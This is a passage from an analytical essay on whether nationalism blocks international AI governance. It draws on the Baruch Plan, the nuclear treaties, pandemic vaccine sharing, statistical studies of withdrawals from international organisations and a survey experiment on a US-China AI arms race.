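| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
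|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns all uranium mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants but leaves more mining and refining to private companies | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | Production ends at a stage to be decided | Production ends once controls and punishments work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Early warning gives other countries time to respond | Punishment without a veto | National penalties, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

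Both sides concentrated on the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that summer that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Acheson and Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, thought it was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, and a veto would not stop them. The Commission's final report mentioned that a grave violation might justify self-defence, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Baruch had told the American public how important it was to remove the veto in atomic matters, which may have made it hard for him to compromise.

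The Soviet position on inspection softened during the year. In July, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace. In October, a scientific adviser warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an article on newly released documents from Stalin's files, cautions that he may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Offering a plausible alternative to Baruch's plan helped him deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly.

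On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place control clearly under the Security Council, effectively rewrote the UN Charter by removing the veto, and did not begin with a ban on atomic weapons. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

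### Why it failed

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Stalin also had reasonable security grounds for refusing. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States would keep its bombs until much later. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the United States asked to see the Soviet Union's only two cards, its secret uranium and scientific progress, before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn. They also doubt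 that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information to feel safe without revealing so much that it frightened Stalin.

American officials were also reluctant to give up the bomb. Their army was shrinking quickly, and they saw the bomb as a defence against Soviet troops in Europe. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guaranteeing that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If American officials had known how soon their monopoly would end, they might have made more concessions to reach an agreement.

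Secrecy encouraged this overconfidence and distorted the public debate. Many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" and that sharing it would give the Soviet Union the bomb. Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public and that the real obstacles were industrial, but few people listened. News of Soviet spying made matters worse, as did disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran.

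Domestic politics also limited the deals Washington could offer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted it. Congress was also debating whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy at home. Republicans mostly sided with the military, which also opposed international control, so the two debates became one partisan fight. Putnam's two-level game describes this kind of domestic constraint, which applied even though the president's own government had proposed the agreement.

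Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, so removing any one of these causes would probably not have prevented it. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or two sides of equal strength.

Nationalism does not seem to be among the leading causes if it means nationalist parties in power. Truman's government had just helped to found the United Nations, and Baruch dismissed talk of "narrow sovereignty" as "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation". Soviet ideology was also officially internationalist. Both governments nevertheless put their own country's security and independence first, as a nationalist would. The case suggests that replacing nationalist leaders would not be enough to make a single authority over a decisive technology feasible. Ten governments did vote for such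 an authority, more than many people would expect for so radical an idea, but only the United States among them had a bomb to give up.

### Narrower agreements between the same rivals

Over the next two decades, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much less ambitious arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 after a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower, helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. It does not own the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants. In its early years, it inspected only the materials and plants that governments placed under its supervision. Lilienthal's consultants had thought it hopeless to let countries keep dangerous plants and have inspectors visit them. The IAEA's founders accepted that arrangement, but their agency did not have to guarantee that the great powers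 disarmed.

The test ban of 1963 shows how negotiators can save an agreement by asking for less. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had hoped to ban all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The two sides could not agree on a number, so the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

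Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons, and did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to give up any warheads. Both superpowers had an interest in these restrictions, since neither wanted West Germany, for example, to have its own bomb.

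These agreements did not depend on friendship or a shared political identity. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, American soldiers were fighting a Soviet-supplied army in Vietnam. Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks later, which delayed the US Senate's approval until the following year but did not prevent it. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that the two rivals had also agreed in 1967 on a treaty that called outer space the "province of all mankind".

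Several things had changed since 1946. The Soviet Union had its own bomb, so an agreement no longer required one side to disarm while the other caught up. The two arsenals had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and each side could soon destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Further tests and weapons therefore added less to either side's security. Each side could use satellites, air samples and seismometers to watch the other without sending inspectors. Stalin had died in 1953, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. These changes overlapped, so we can't tell from history which mattered most. They give some support to the view in *Before parity* that talks on controlling AI will become credible only when China has caught up. But equality between the two sides only made limited agreements easier and did not revive the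 plan for international ownership.

Nationalism did affect who joined. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, wanted an independent nuclear force and refused to sign either treaty. China denounced the test ban as a fraud and tested its first bomb a year later. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let some countries keep nuclear weapons but not others. France and China joined that treaty in 1992, but India never has. The agreements between the two strongest powers survived these refusals because the holdouts were too weak to threaten the balance between those two powers. A single global community would have been much more vulnerable to such refusals because, by definition, it needs nearly every country to join.

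### A shared virus and a competition for vaccines

Cooperation might seem easier in a pandemic than over atomic weapons. An atomic bomb gives its owner an advantage over others, but no government wanted the coronavirus to spread, and new variants that arose in one country soon reached the rest. If a common threat could override nationalism, we would expect the pandemic to have done so in 2020.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners created COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, and it needed two more years to approach its target. Richer countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX could raise enough money. Canada alone ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over.

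Some of the governments that put their own countries first were nationalist. Trump refused to join COVAX in September 2020. In India, Modi's government exported tens of millions of doses in early 2021 and presented them as a gift to the world, but it stopped most exports that spring when infections surged at home. The halt badly hurt COVAX, which depended on an Indian manufacturer. Like the International Solar Alliance, the exports suggest that a nationalist government may share generously when sharing requires little sacrifice and brings prestige, but the halt shows that it may also stop quickly.

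Governments not led by nationalists also held back vaccines. Joe Biden brought the United States into COVAX and promised it $4 billion, but for months his administration kept millions of doses of a vaccine that American regulators had not approved. Italy, under the centrist Mario Draghi, blocked a vaccine shipment to Australia in March 2021. Any elected government would find it hard to send vaccines abroad while its own voters were dying. "Vaccine nationalism" is a somewhat misleading name, because the behaviour did not require nationalist beliefs.

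### What populism may add

In late 2020, Pevehouse proposed several ways populism could make cooperation harder in *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism*. Populists regard international organisations as part of the elite, so they may ignore these organisations' advice even when it favours their own country. They might take pride in public criticism from these bodies, which sometimes shames governments into complying. They may also refuse to delegate decisions to foreign officials, whom they do not count as part of "the people". And they may reject an agreement that would benefit their country if they think elites at home would benefit most.

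Pevehouse expects nationalists, whether or not they are populists, to worry about how much other countries gain, because a rival could turn those gains into power. A nationalist government might therefore accept an AI agency run by experts if the agency preserved the country's lead.

These were hypotheses, and Pevehouse cites some evidence against a simple version of them. In a survey experiment in five European countries, Madsen and colleagues asked about international courts that overrule national ones. People objected more to rulings they disliked than to the loss of national authority. Pevehouse also warns that cause and effect may run in both directions, because international institutions that take over national decisions can provoke a populist backlash.

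The American withdrawal from WHO fits parts of this account. Trump gave notice in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In his order, he accused WHO of mishandling the pandemic and of giving in to political pressure from its members. He also complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has a much larger population. This last complaint is the concern with relative gains that Pevehouse expects of nationalists. But one leader's decision can't show how much nationalism, populism or anger at WHO's early handling of the outbreak each contributed. The reversals also show how little an international organisation can rely on a member whose two main parties disagree about it.

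### A pandemic treaty without the United States

The same order ended American participation in talks on a treaty to prepare for the next pandemic, but the other countries continued. According to WHO, its member states adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. Slovakia, whose prime minister had attacked the agreement as a threat to sovereignty, had demanded the vote. Italy and Russia abstained, but so did Poland, which did not have a nationalist government.

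The negotiators had made the agreement easier for nationalists to accept by stating in its text that WHO gains no power to change national laws or to order lockdowns or vaccinations. This wording addressed a widespread fear, but it also means that the agreement depends on each government's willingness to act. The agreement is much closer to a set of common standards than to the authority Baruch proposed, with its "sure punishment".

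Governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that discover a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

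The Assembly was supposed to consider the finished annex in May 2026, but negotiators missed that deadline. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) urged them to complete the work. In July, WHO (2026) reported progress but said that more talks were necessary. A week of negotiations in September also ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists the questions that delegates discussed: which pathogens the system should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee the advisory group. Delegates told Ramakrishnan that the mood was calm and that they saw no reason to rush. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), however, one of the agreement's architects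 warned about the consequences of delay.

France's ambassador for global health, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November, member states ended the latest round by renewing their commitment to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

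Despite the common threat, governments therefore put national interest first during the emergency, when vaccines were scarce. The threat did lead most of them to accept a treaty afterwards, even without the largest contributor to WHO's budget. The remaining disputes are mainly about what each country must give and will get. Such disputes would arise even between governments with no nationalist leanings, though nationalist politicians can make concessions politically harder at home.

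### How AI differs

Fear of AI may be harder to turn into an agreement than fear of atomic bombs. By 1946, people had seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI accidents can seem subtle, theoretical or even fantastic, and that a comparable disaster may not happen before governments need to act. The historical evidence for Chatham House's expectation that a crisis will eventually produce stronger AI governance is mixed. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about a test ban within a year, but a pandemic that killed millions has so far led only to an unfinished treaty.

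The superpowers also reached a point at which more nuclear weapons gave little extra security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. If a better model always brings a further military or economic advantage, two equally strong countries may want to keep racing. In that case, the main condition that made nuclear agreements easier might never exist for AI.

Private ownership is an even larger difference. In 1946, the American government controlled the plants and bombs it offered to hand over. Companies now own most of the leading American models and the data centres that run them. A president who promised to transfer these to an international authority would need the companies' consent or a law to compel them, and the companies could lobby against such a law. Vaccines are a closer comparison, since private manufacturers make them and governments have to decide what those manufacturers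 owe the rest of the world. Years of argument over how much vaccine production to share suggest that sharing the benefits of AI, which could be worth far more, would be at least as difficult.

AI also develops much faster than governments have negotiated treaties. Eleven years passed between Baruch's speech and the founding of the IAEA, and another eleven before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments negotiated the Pandemic Agreement for more than three years before adopting it without its annex. By comparison, Asia Society puts China's lag in AI at only a few months. A detailed treaty on today's systems could be out of date before anyone ratified it, so an AI agreement would need a way to revise its limits.

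Cheating would also be more dangerous with AI because a cheater could act sooner. Baruch thought that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, so other countries would have had some time to respond. A government that seized an international data centre, together with the weights of a powerful model, could start using the model almost immediately. Spreading shared data centres among several countries, as Lilienthal's consultants proposed for atomic plants, would preserve a balance between them but give the others very little warning.

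Negotiators would also find it harder to define what an AI agreement forbids. Scott contrasts the clear milestones of the space race, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon, with the continuous and diffuse progress of AI. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event that a treaty can ban, but AI negotiators would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate, much as health negotiators are still trying to define a pathogen with pandemic potential.

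The atomic case is most useful for thinking about inspection. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI. Few factories can make them, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, so an inspector would face the old problem of judging what a facility is for. The consultants' solution suggests a simpler rule, in which a treaty would require countries to register every large cluster of advanced chips. An unregistered cluster would then be a violation whatever its purpose, like an unauthorised uranium mine.

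That rule would not work as well for AI as it would have for uranium. Anyone can copy a trained model, and better methods may let people train equally dangerous ones with fewer chips, so inspectors might have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. As with denaturing, a government might hope for a technical safeguard, in this case selling chips that can run AI models but cannot train powerful ones. An agreement built on that hope would fail if engineers found a way around the restriction. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore face a harder technical task than the original agency did, even if governments wanted to cooperate.

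## Statistical studies of nationalist governments and international organisations

The atomic negotiations and the pandemic are only two cases, but political scientists have also compared many countries over many years to find out whether nationalist or populist governments cooperate less than others. These studies look at whether governments leave organisations, ratify treaties, report data and sign agreements, but none of them includes a treaty on AI.

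### Does nationalism make countries leave?

After the Brexit vote and Trump's first withdrawals, many commentators blamed nationalism for a retreat from international organisations. In 2019, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas tested this explanation on 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They recorded whether each member country left each organisation in each year up to 2014 and estimated how nine factors changed the odds of leaving.

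The study's main source on nationalism was a database that classifies political parties by their platforms and goes back only to 1975. The study used seven measures of nationalism, which covered the executive, the wider government and the opposition. Nationalist countries seemed somewhat more likely to leave international organisations, but none of the seven results was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Nationalism still made no clear difference among countries with similar levels of democracy and economic growth.

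Geopolitics predicted withdrawals much better. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members, or when an important member had already left. Democracy had a smaller influence. Democracies left more often than other countries, but countries in general were less likely to leave organisations whose members were mostly democracies.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that governments publicly gave a reason related to nationalism for fewer than 3% of withdrawals. This figure can understate the role of nationalism, because nationalist governments often describe their grievances in other terms. For instance, Trump's complaint about how much the United States paid the World Health Organization could count as a dispute about money.

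Choi (2022), whose abstract appears in *Books and Articles by Seung-Whan Choi*, used a different measure and found the opposite, that nationalism was a key cause of withdrawals from international organisations. Choi objected that a leader can be more nationalist than the party's platform, and instead used ratings by country experts, collected by the V-Dem project, of how far each government relied on nationalism to justify its rule.

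Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had already answered this criticism in a letter, *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (2021). They explained that they had deliberately measured the nationalism of states, because leaders often cannot withdraw alone. When Trump seemed ready to leave NATO in 2018, Congress passed a resolution against withdrawal. Voters took Britain out of the European Union and Greenland out of the European Economic Community by referendum. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also pointed out that Choi's measure does not isolate leaders, since V-Dem's definition of a government includes the cabinet, the ministries and top civil servants.

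Their more serious objection is that V-Dem's experts rate each year after it has ended. An expert who rated the American government for 2020 would have known about Trump's notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization, and might have rated the government as more nationalist because of it. The withdrawal would then have partly caused the rating that is supposed to explain it.

Neither measure is good enough to settle the dispute. Party platforms avoid the problem of hindsight, but they could easily miss a leader who has taken over a party with an older, more moderate programme. The letter also notes that, in Choi's results, the effect of nationalism is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of disagreement with other members. The letter presents this result as support for its position, but the result also helps Choi, since disagreement is one of the two main causes that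 Choi's critics proposed.

Which measure is more relevant to an AI agreement depends on who could end it. If a president could withdraw by signing an order, their own nationalism would matter a great deal, but if withdrawal needed a legislative vote, the parties' views would matter more. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that leaders may have played a larger role in recent American cases.

### How often countries leave and return

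Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, have since extended their data to 534 organisations and 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The remaining 387 were withdrawals, an average of three to four a year worldwide. Nationalist governments have been far more common than withdrawals, so most of them must have stayed in most of their organisations.

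Countries often threaten to leave international organisations as a way of bargaining. By one estimate in the brief, governments carry out only about 10% of these threats. In 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, particularly relative to China's, and Trump cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Most organisations have such a period, usually six months to a year, which gives the remaining members time to negotiate.

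Declining countries have more reason to threaten to leave an international organisation, because they expect to have less bargaining power later, whereas rising countries can wait. By this logic, a country whose lead in AI was shrinking would be more likely to threaten to leave an agreement than one that was catching up.

About half of the countries that withdraw from international organisations return. The United States left UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, rejoined in 1962, left in 1970 and rejoined in 1977.

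This record is less reassuring for AI than for whaling or culture. A country that left an AI agreement for three years could build the prohibited systems and return with an advantage over the members that stayed. A one-year waiting period would also be long compared with a lead of a few months. Negotiators could require a departing country to keep accepting inspections for some time, but a government determined to race might ignore that rule too.

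Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no tendency for countries to leave powerful organisations more often than weak ones, which seems to contradict the idea that nationalists rebel against institutions with real authority. But governments choose which organisations to join, and those most opposed to a powerful body may never become members. A study of exits therefore can't show how many governments would refuse to join a strong AI institution.

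### The American memorandum of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump issued a memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. The memorandum originated in an executive order of February 2025, which called for a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*).

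Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the list is less drastic than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list are forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. Some bodies on the list, such as the United Nations University, which published the brief, have no member states, so the United States cannot leave them.

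Trump did not withdraw from the United Nations itself, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or from the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this an à la carte approach, in which the administration leaves smaller bodies it cares little about or cannot control. A nationalist American government might therefore accept an AI institution that gave it special powers, but other countries would then have to accept the sort of inequality that led India to reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

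The brief may still understate the change. It concludes that withdrawals are not becoming more common, but its data end in 2022, before Trump's second term. Even a handful of formal withdrawals by one country would equal a normal year's total worldwide. The introduction to the interview in Cottiero (2026), *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations*, calls the US retreat "dramatic". The brief's dataset also excludes informal forums and coalitions, which make up much of Trump's list and are the form that early cooperation on AI is likely to take.

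Trump is also unusual among populists. According to The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism*, most right-wing populists in power attack international bodies but avoid leaving, because an exit could make them look incompetent or irresponsible. Trump's case exposes a weakness in the statistical studies. Their averages across nearly 200 countries mainly describe smaller states, because very few countries have ever been great powers, and fewer still under nationalist leaders. Smaller states have more to lose by leaving and less chance of getting their way alone.

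A powerful country's exit may also prompt others to leave, although most withdrawals do not. Eight countries left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in the five years after Britain withdrew in 2012: Lithuania first, then New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. Britain's example may have encouraged them, or they may have shared its complaints.

International organisations usually survive the withdrawal of member states. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse, although they warn in a later brief that the departure of founding members raises the risk. They also suggest in the brief that the American exit from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining members agree on a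 pandemic treaty. An AI organisation might also survive an American exit but fail at its main task, because it would have no authority over the American companies that build many of the most powerful models.

### Ratifying treaties

*Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) measured how long 165 countries took to ratify 350 treaties adopted since 1945. It compared left-wing, centrist and right-wing leaders, controlling for democracy, the role of parliament, rivalries with other states and treaty type.

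| Average time to ratify, in years | Left-wing leader | Centrist leader | Right-wing leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, whole period | 6.9 | 7.15 | 7.4 |
| Democracies | 6.2 | 6.5 | Almost 6.9 |
| During the Cold War | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Left-wing and right-wing leaders differed by about six months overall in how long they took to ratify treaties, and the difference came mainly from the Cold War. Vignoli and Onderco found no difference after 1989 or among non-democracies, where leaders of every ideology took a little less than eight years. Whether a country was a democracy mattered more than its leader's ideology. In any given year, a democracy was about 18% more likely to ratify a treaty than a non-democracy, while a country with a left-wing leader was only about 6% more likely than one with a centrist or right-wing leader.

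These results provide little direct evidence about nationalism, because the study classified leaders by their economic views. A nationalist and an internationalist who favoured free markets would both count as right-wing, and the average could hide a large difference between them. In Brazil, for example, Michel Temer's centre-right government signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but ratification stopped under the far-right president Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under the left-wing president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

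The sample also makes cooperation look easier than it would be for AI. Transport and communications account for 74 of the treaties and disarmament for only 13. For each treaty, the data omit countries that had neither signed nor ratified it, so the averages exclude the firmest refusals. This omission may partly explain why Vignoli and Onderco found, to their surprise, that the five permanent members of the Security Council ratified treaties faster than other countries.

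### Withholding information

A government can also weaken an organisation without leaving it. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Global Governance under Populism*, examined whether populist leaders give international organisations less scientific information. They expected populists to share less because populists distrust both the experts who collect the data and the international officials who use it.

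Carnegie and colleagues counted how many of 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment were missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. Their list of populists came from a survey of academic writing that identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers. To separate the effect of the leader from permanent features of the country, they compared each country with itself under different leaders.

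Carnegie and colleagues found that three or four more of the 252 indicators went missing when a populist took office. This change is small, at 7% of a standard deviation, but it is about as large as the change they would expect if a country fell seven points on a democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10. The pattern was clearest for figures that governments supplied directly. They found no clear effect on figures that outsiders had estimated, or on economic and other non-scientific data.

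Accuracy suffered more. Developed countries must report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations every year. Under populists, the gap between these reports and independent estimates was about 25% wider. The errors went in both directions, so populist governments do not seem to have been systematically hiding emissions. Independent experts also check the reports, which makes cheating difficult. Carnegie and colleagues think a loss of expertise is the more likely cause. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing populist president of Mexico, cut funding for scientific institutes, and Bolsonaro removed scientists who tracked deforestation in the Amazon.

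Populism appears to matter here independently of nationalism. The link between populism and missing data remained when Carnegie and colleagues accounted for V-Dem's ratings of how nationalist each government was, and when they excluded the United States. Reporting tended to recover within three years of a populist leaving office.

The paper mentions AI as an area where such behaviour could cause trouble. A channel for reporting AI accidents would depend on governments that were willing to report and had staff who understood what had happened. A populist government that had dismissed those specialists might fail to report a serious accident without intending to hide anything. The effect may also differ in size for AI, since an accident report could reveal a country's capabilities to a rival, which figures on disease or methane seldom do.

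### Cooperation on nationalist terms

*Beyond Exit* (2024) distinguishes four types of disengagement and notes that only a few populist governments have withdrawn from an institution. Destradi (2026), in *Populists at the United Nations*, reaches a similar conclusion from several decades of General Assembly votes. Populists' conduct varied with their ideology and circumstances, and they seemed to be changing the United Nations from within more than rejecting it. But most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a vote there shows much less commitment than accepting an inspection.

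The JOP blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* summarises research on populist leaders who criticise international organisations in public but work with them in private. In AI governance, a leader might denounce an international agency at rallies while officials quietly exchanged safety information with it. This arrangement would be fragile because the leader could not defend it publicly if an opponent revealed it.

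In a 2025 study of the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations examine each other's human rights records, Choi found that nationalist leaders did not reject every recommendation. Choi argues that they resist pressure when their political survival is at stake, consider recommendations on less important matters, and may welcome help with education and training because it improves their reputation abroad. A nationalist government might similarly accept training for AI safety inspectors but refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

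Nationalist pressure can even produce new agreements. Rojas Venzor (2026), in *How Populism Reshapes Migration Policy*, collected thirty years of data from five continents on bilateral security arrangements to control migration. Democratic governments were most likely to make these arrangements when right-wing populist parties threatened them at elections, and the effect was strongest for left-of-centre governments. Rojas Venzor explains this as co-optation, in which a government adopts part of its opponents' programme to win back voters. The partners were often authoritarian states with poor human rights records.

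In Putnam's terms, nationalist opposition can therefore enlarge a government's win-set as well as shrink it, depending on what the agreement does. A migration deal keeps foreigners out, which is what nationalist voters want. An AI agreement might have similar appeal if it stopped terrorists or hostile states from obtaining dangerous models, but a limit on the country's own laboratories would be much harder to present as a nationalist achievement.

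Some nationalists seek closer ties with the countries that would matter most to an AI agreement. Chivvis and colleagues describe how Viktor Orbán courted Beijing until China became Hungary's largest source of foreign investment. Rodrigo Duterte secured about $24 billion in Chinese deals, loans and aid for the Philippines. The AfD wants closer German ties with China, Russia and Trump's America. Nationalist parties often see themselves as practical and object to foreign policy based on liberal values, so they may find it easier than their opponents to sign a deal with an authoritarian government.

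However, shared nationalism does not reliably unite nationalists. Modi and Erdoğan lead in similar styles, but Erdoğan presents Kashmir as a cause for Muslims everywhere, which puts him in direct conflict with Modi's Hindu nationalism. The main far-right groups in the European Parliament expelled the AfD, partly because parties in other countries remain wary of German power. Chivvis and colleagues conclude that movements that put their own nation first struggle to make the concessions that a common international order requires.

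Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in January 2026 that middle powers are too small to stand up to the superpowers alone and can protect their interests by working together. A nationalist government in a middle power might support international AI rules because they would restrain the United States and China. Its support would help with common standards, but it could not replace the consent of those two countries, which lead in AI.

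### Separating nationalism from rivalry

Rivalry also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because a dangerous rival may make a country more likely both to choose a nationalist leader and to refuse agreements. Vignoli and Onderco found that countries with more rivals took longer to ratify treaties, which suggests this problem is real.

The most relevant evidence on rivals comes from a 2023 study by Choi. Many scholars believe that trade makes conflict less likely because both sides would lose business. Choi found that this effect did not hold under leaders who used nationalism to strengthen their position. Their countries had more military confrontations with trading partners, including some that caused deaths, but were not clearly more likely to go to war. Choi explains this by arguing that even nationalist leaders avoid a war that would do them too much harm.

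If Choi is right, the large volume of trade between the United States and China may restrain them less under nationalist leaders. But the causation could also be reversed, because confrontations with a rival give leaders a reason to appeal to nationalism.

Comparing the same country under different leaders, as Carnegie and colleagues did, removes the influence of factors that stay the same, such as a country's neighbours, but not of a rivalry that worsens just as a nationalist takes office. The method is also hard to apply to the United States and China. They are a single pair of countries, and Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so researchers cannot compare how China negotiates over advanced AI under different leaders.

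## Experiments and opinion surveys on AI cooperation with rivals

In survey experiments, researchers choose at random what each participant reads, so a large difference in the answers must come from the text. This means they don't have to separate the effects of nationalism from those of rivalry. But participants are usually judging hypothetical policies, and agreeing with one has no consequences for them.

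### Three messages about an arms race

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a report on a survey of 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. One part of it, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment on an AI arms race with China. All participants read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars. One group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read a short news article with a different message.

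Respondents then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

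| Message | Argument | Person quoted | Effect on support for military AI | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | −0.06 |
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead | A senior National Security Council official | No clear effect | −0.03 |
| Risk of war | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk | 27% lower | −0.12 |
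| Common humanity | The race could lead to war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | No clear effect | −0.01 |

None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements. The overall correlation between the two responses was only −0.05, so knowing someone's view on military AI would hardly help predict their view on cooperating with China.

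A politician who supports military AI may therefore be able to propose a safety agreement without losing voters who favor military AI. But respondents may have agreed with both statements because they hadn't noticed a conflict between them. They didn't have to choose between the policies, as a treaty that capped military AI would force them to, so the experiment can't show which one they would give up. The warning about war made respondents somewhat more likely to see the policies as alternatives, but the correlation was still weak.

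The nationalist message may have failed because everyone had already read about an arms race with China. One short article is also a poor substitute for years of speeches and news coverage, so the result doesn't rule out that nationalist campaigns have an effect.

The success of the risk message is harder to interpret, because the common humanity message also warned of war and had no effect. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking on this subject, or the appeal to humanity may have weakened the warning. The result could also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons (three messages for each of two statements), and at the usual 5% threshold about one such experiment in four would produce at least one false positive.

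The same survey asked how much people trusted various bodies to manage AI in the public interest. GovAI reports an average score of 1.06 for the United Nations and 1.05 for the US federal government. Technology companies did better, at 1.33. If nationalism were the main reason for distrusting the United Nations, we would expect these Americans to have trusted their own government more than the United Nations.

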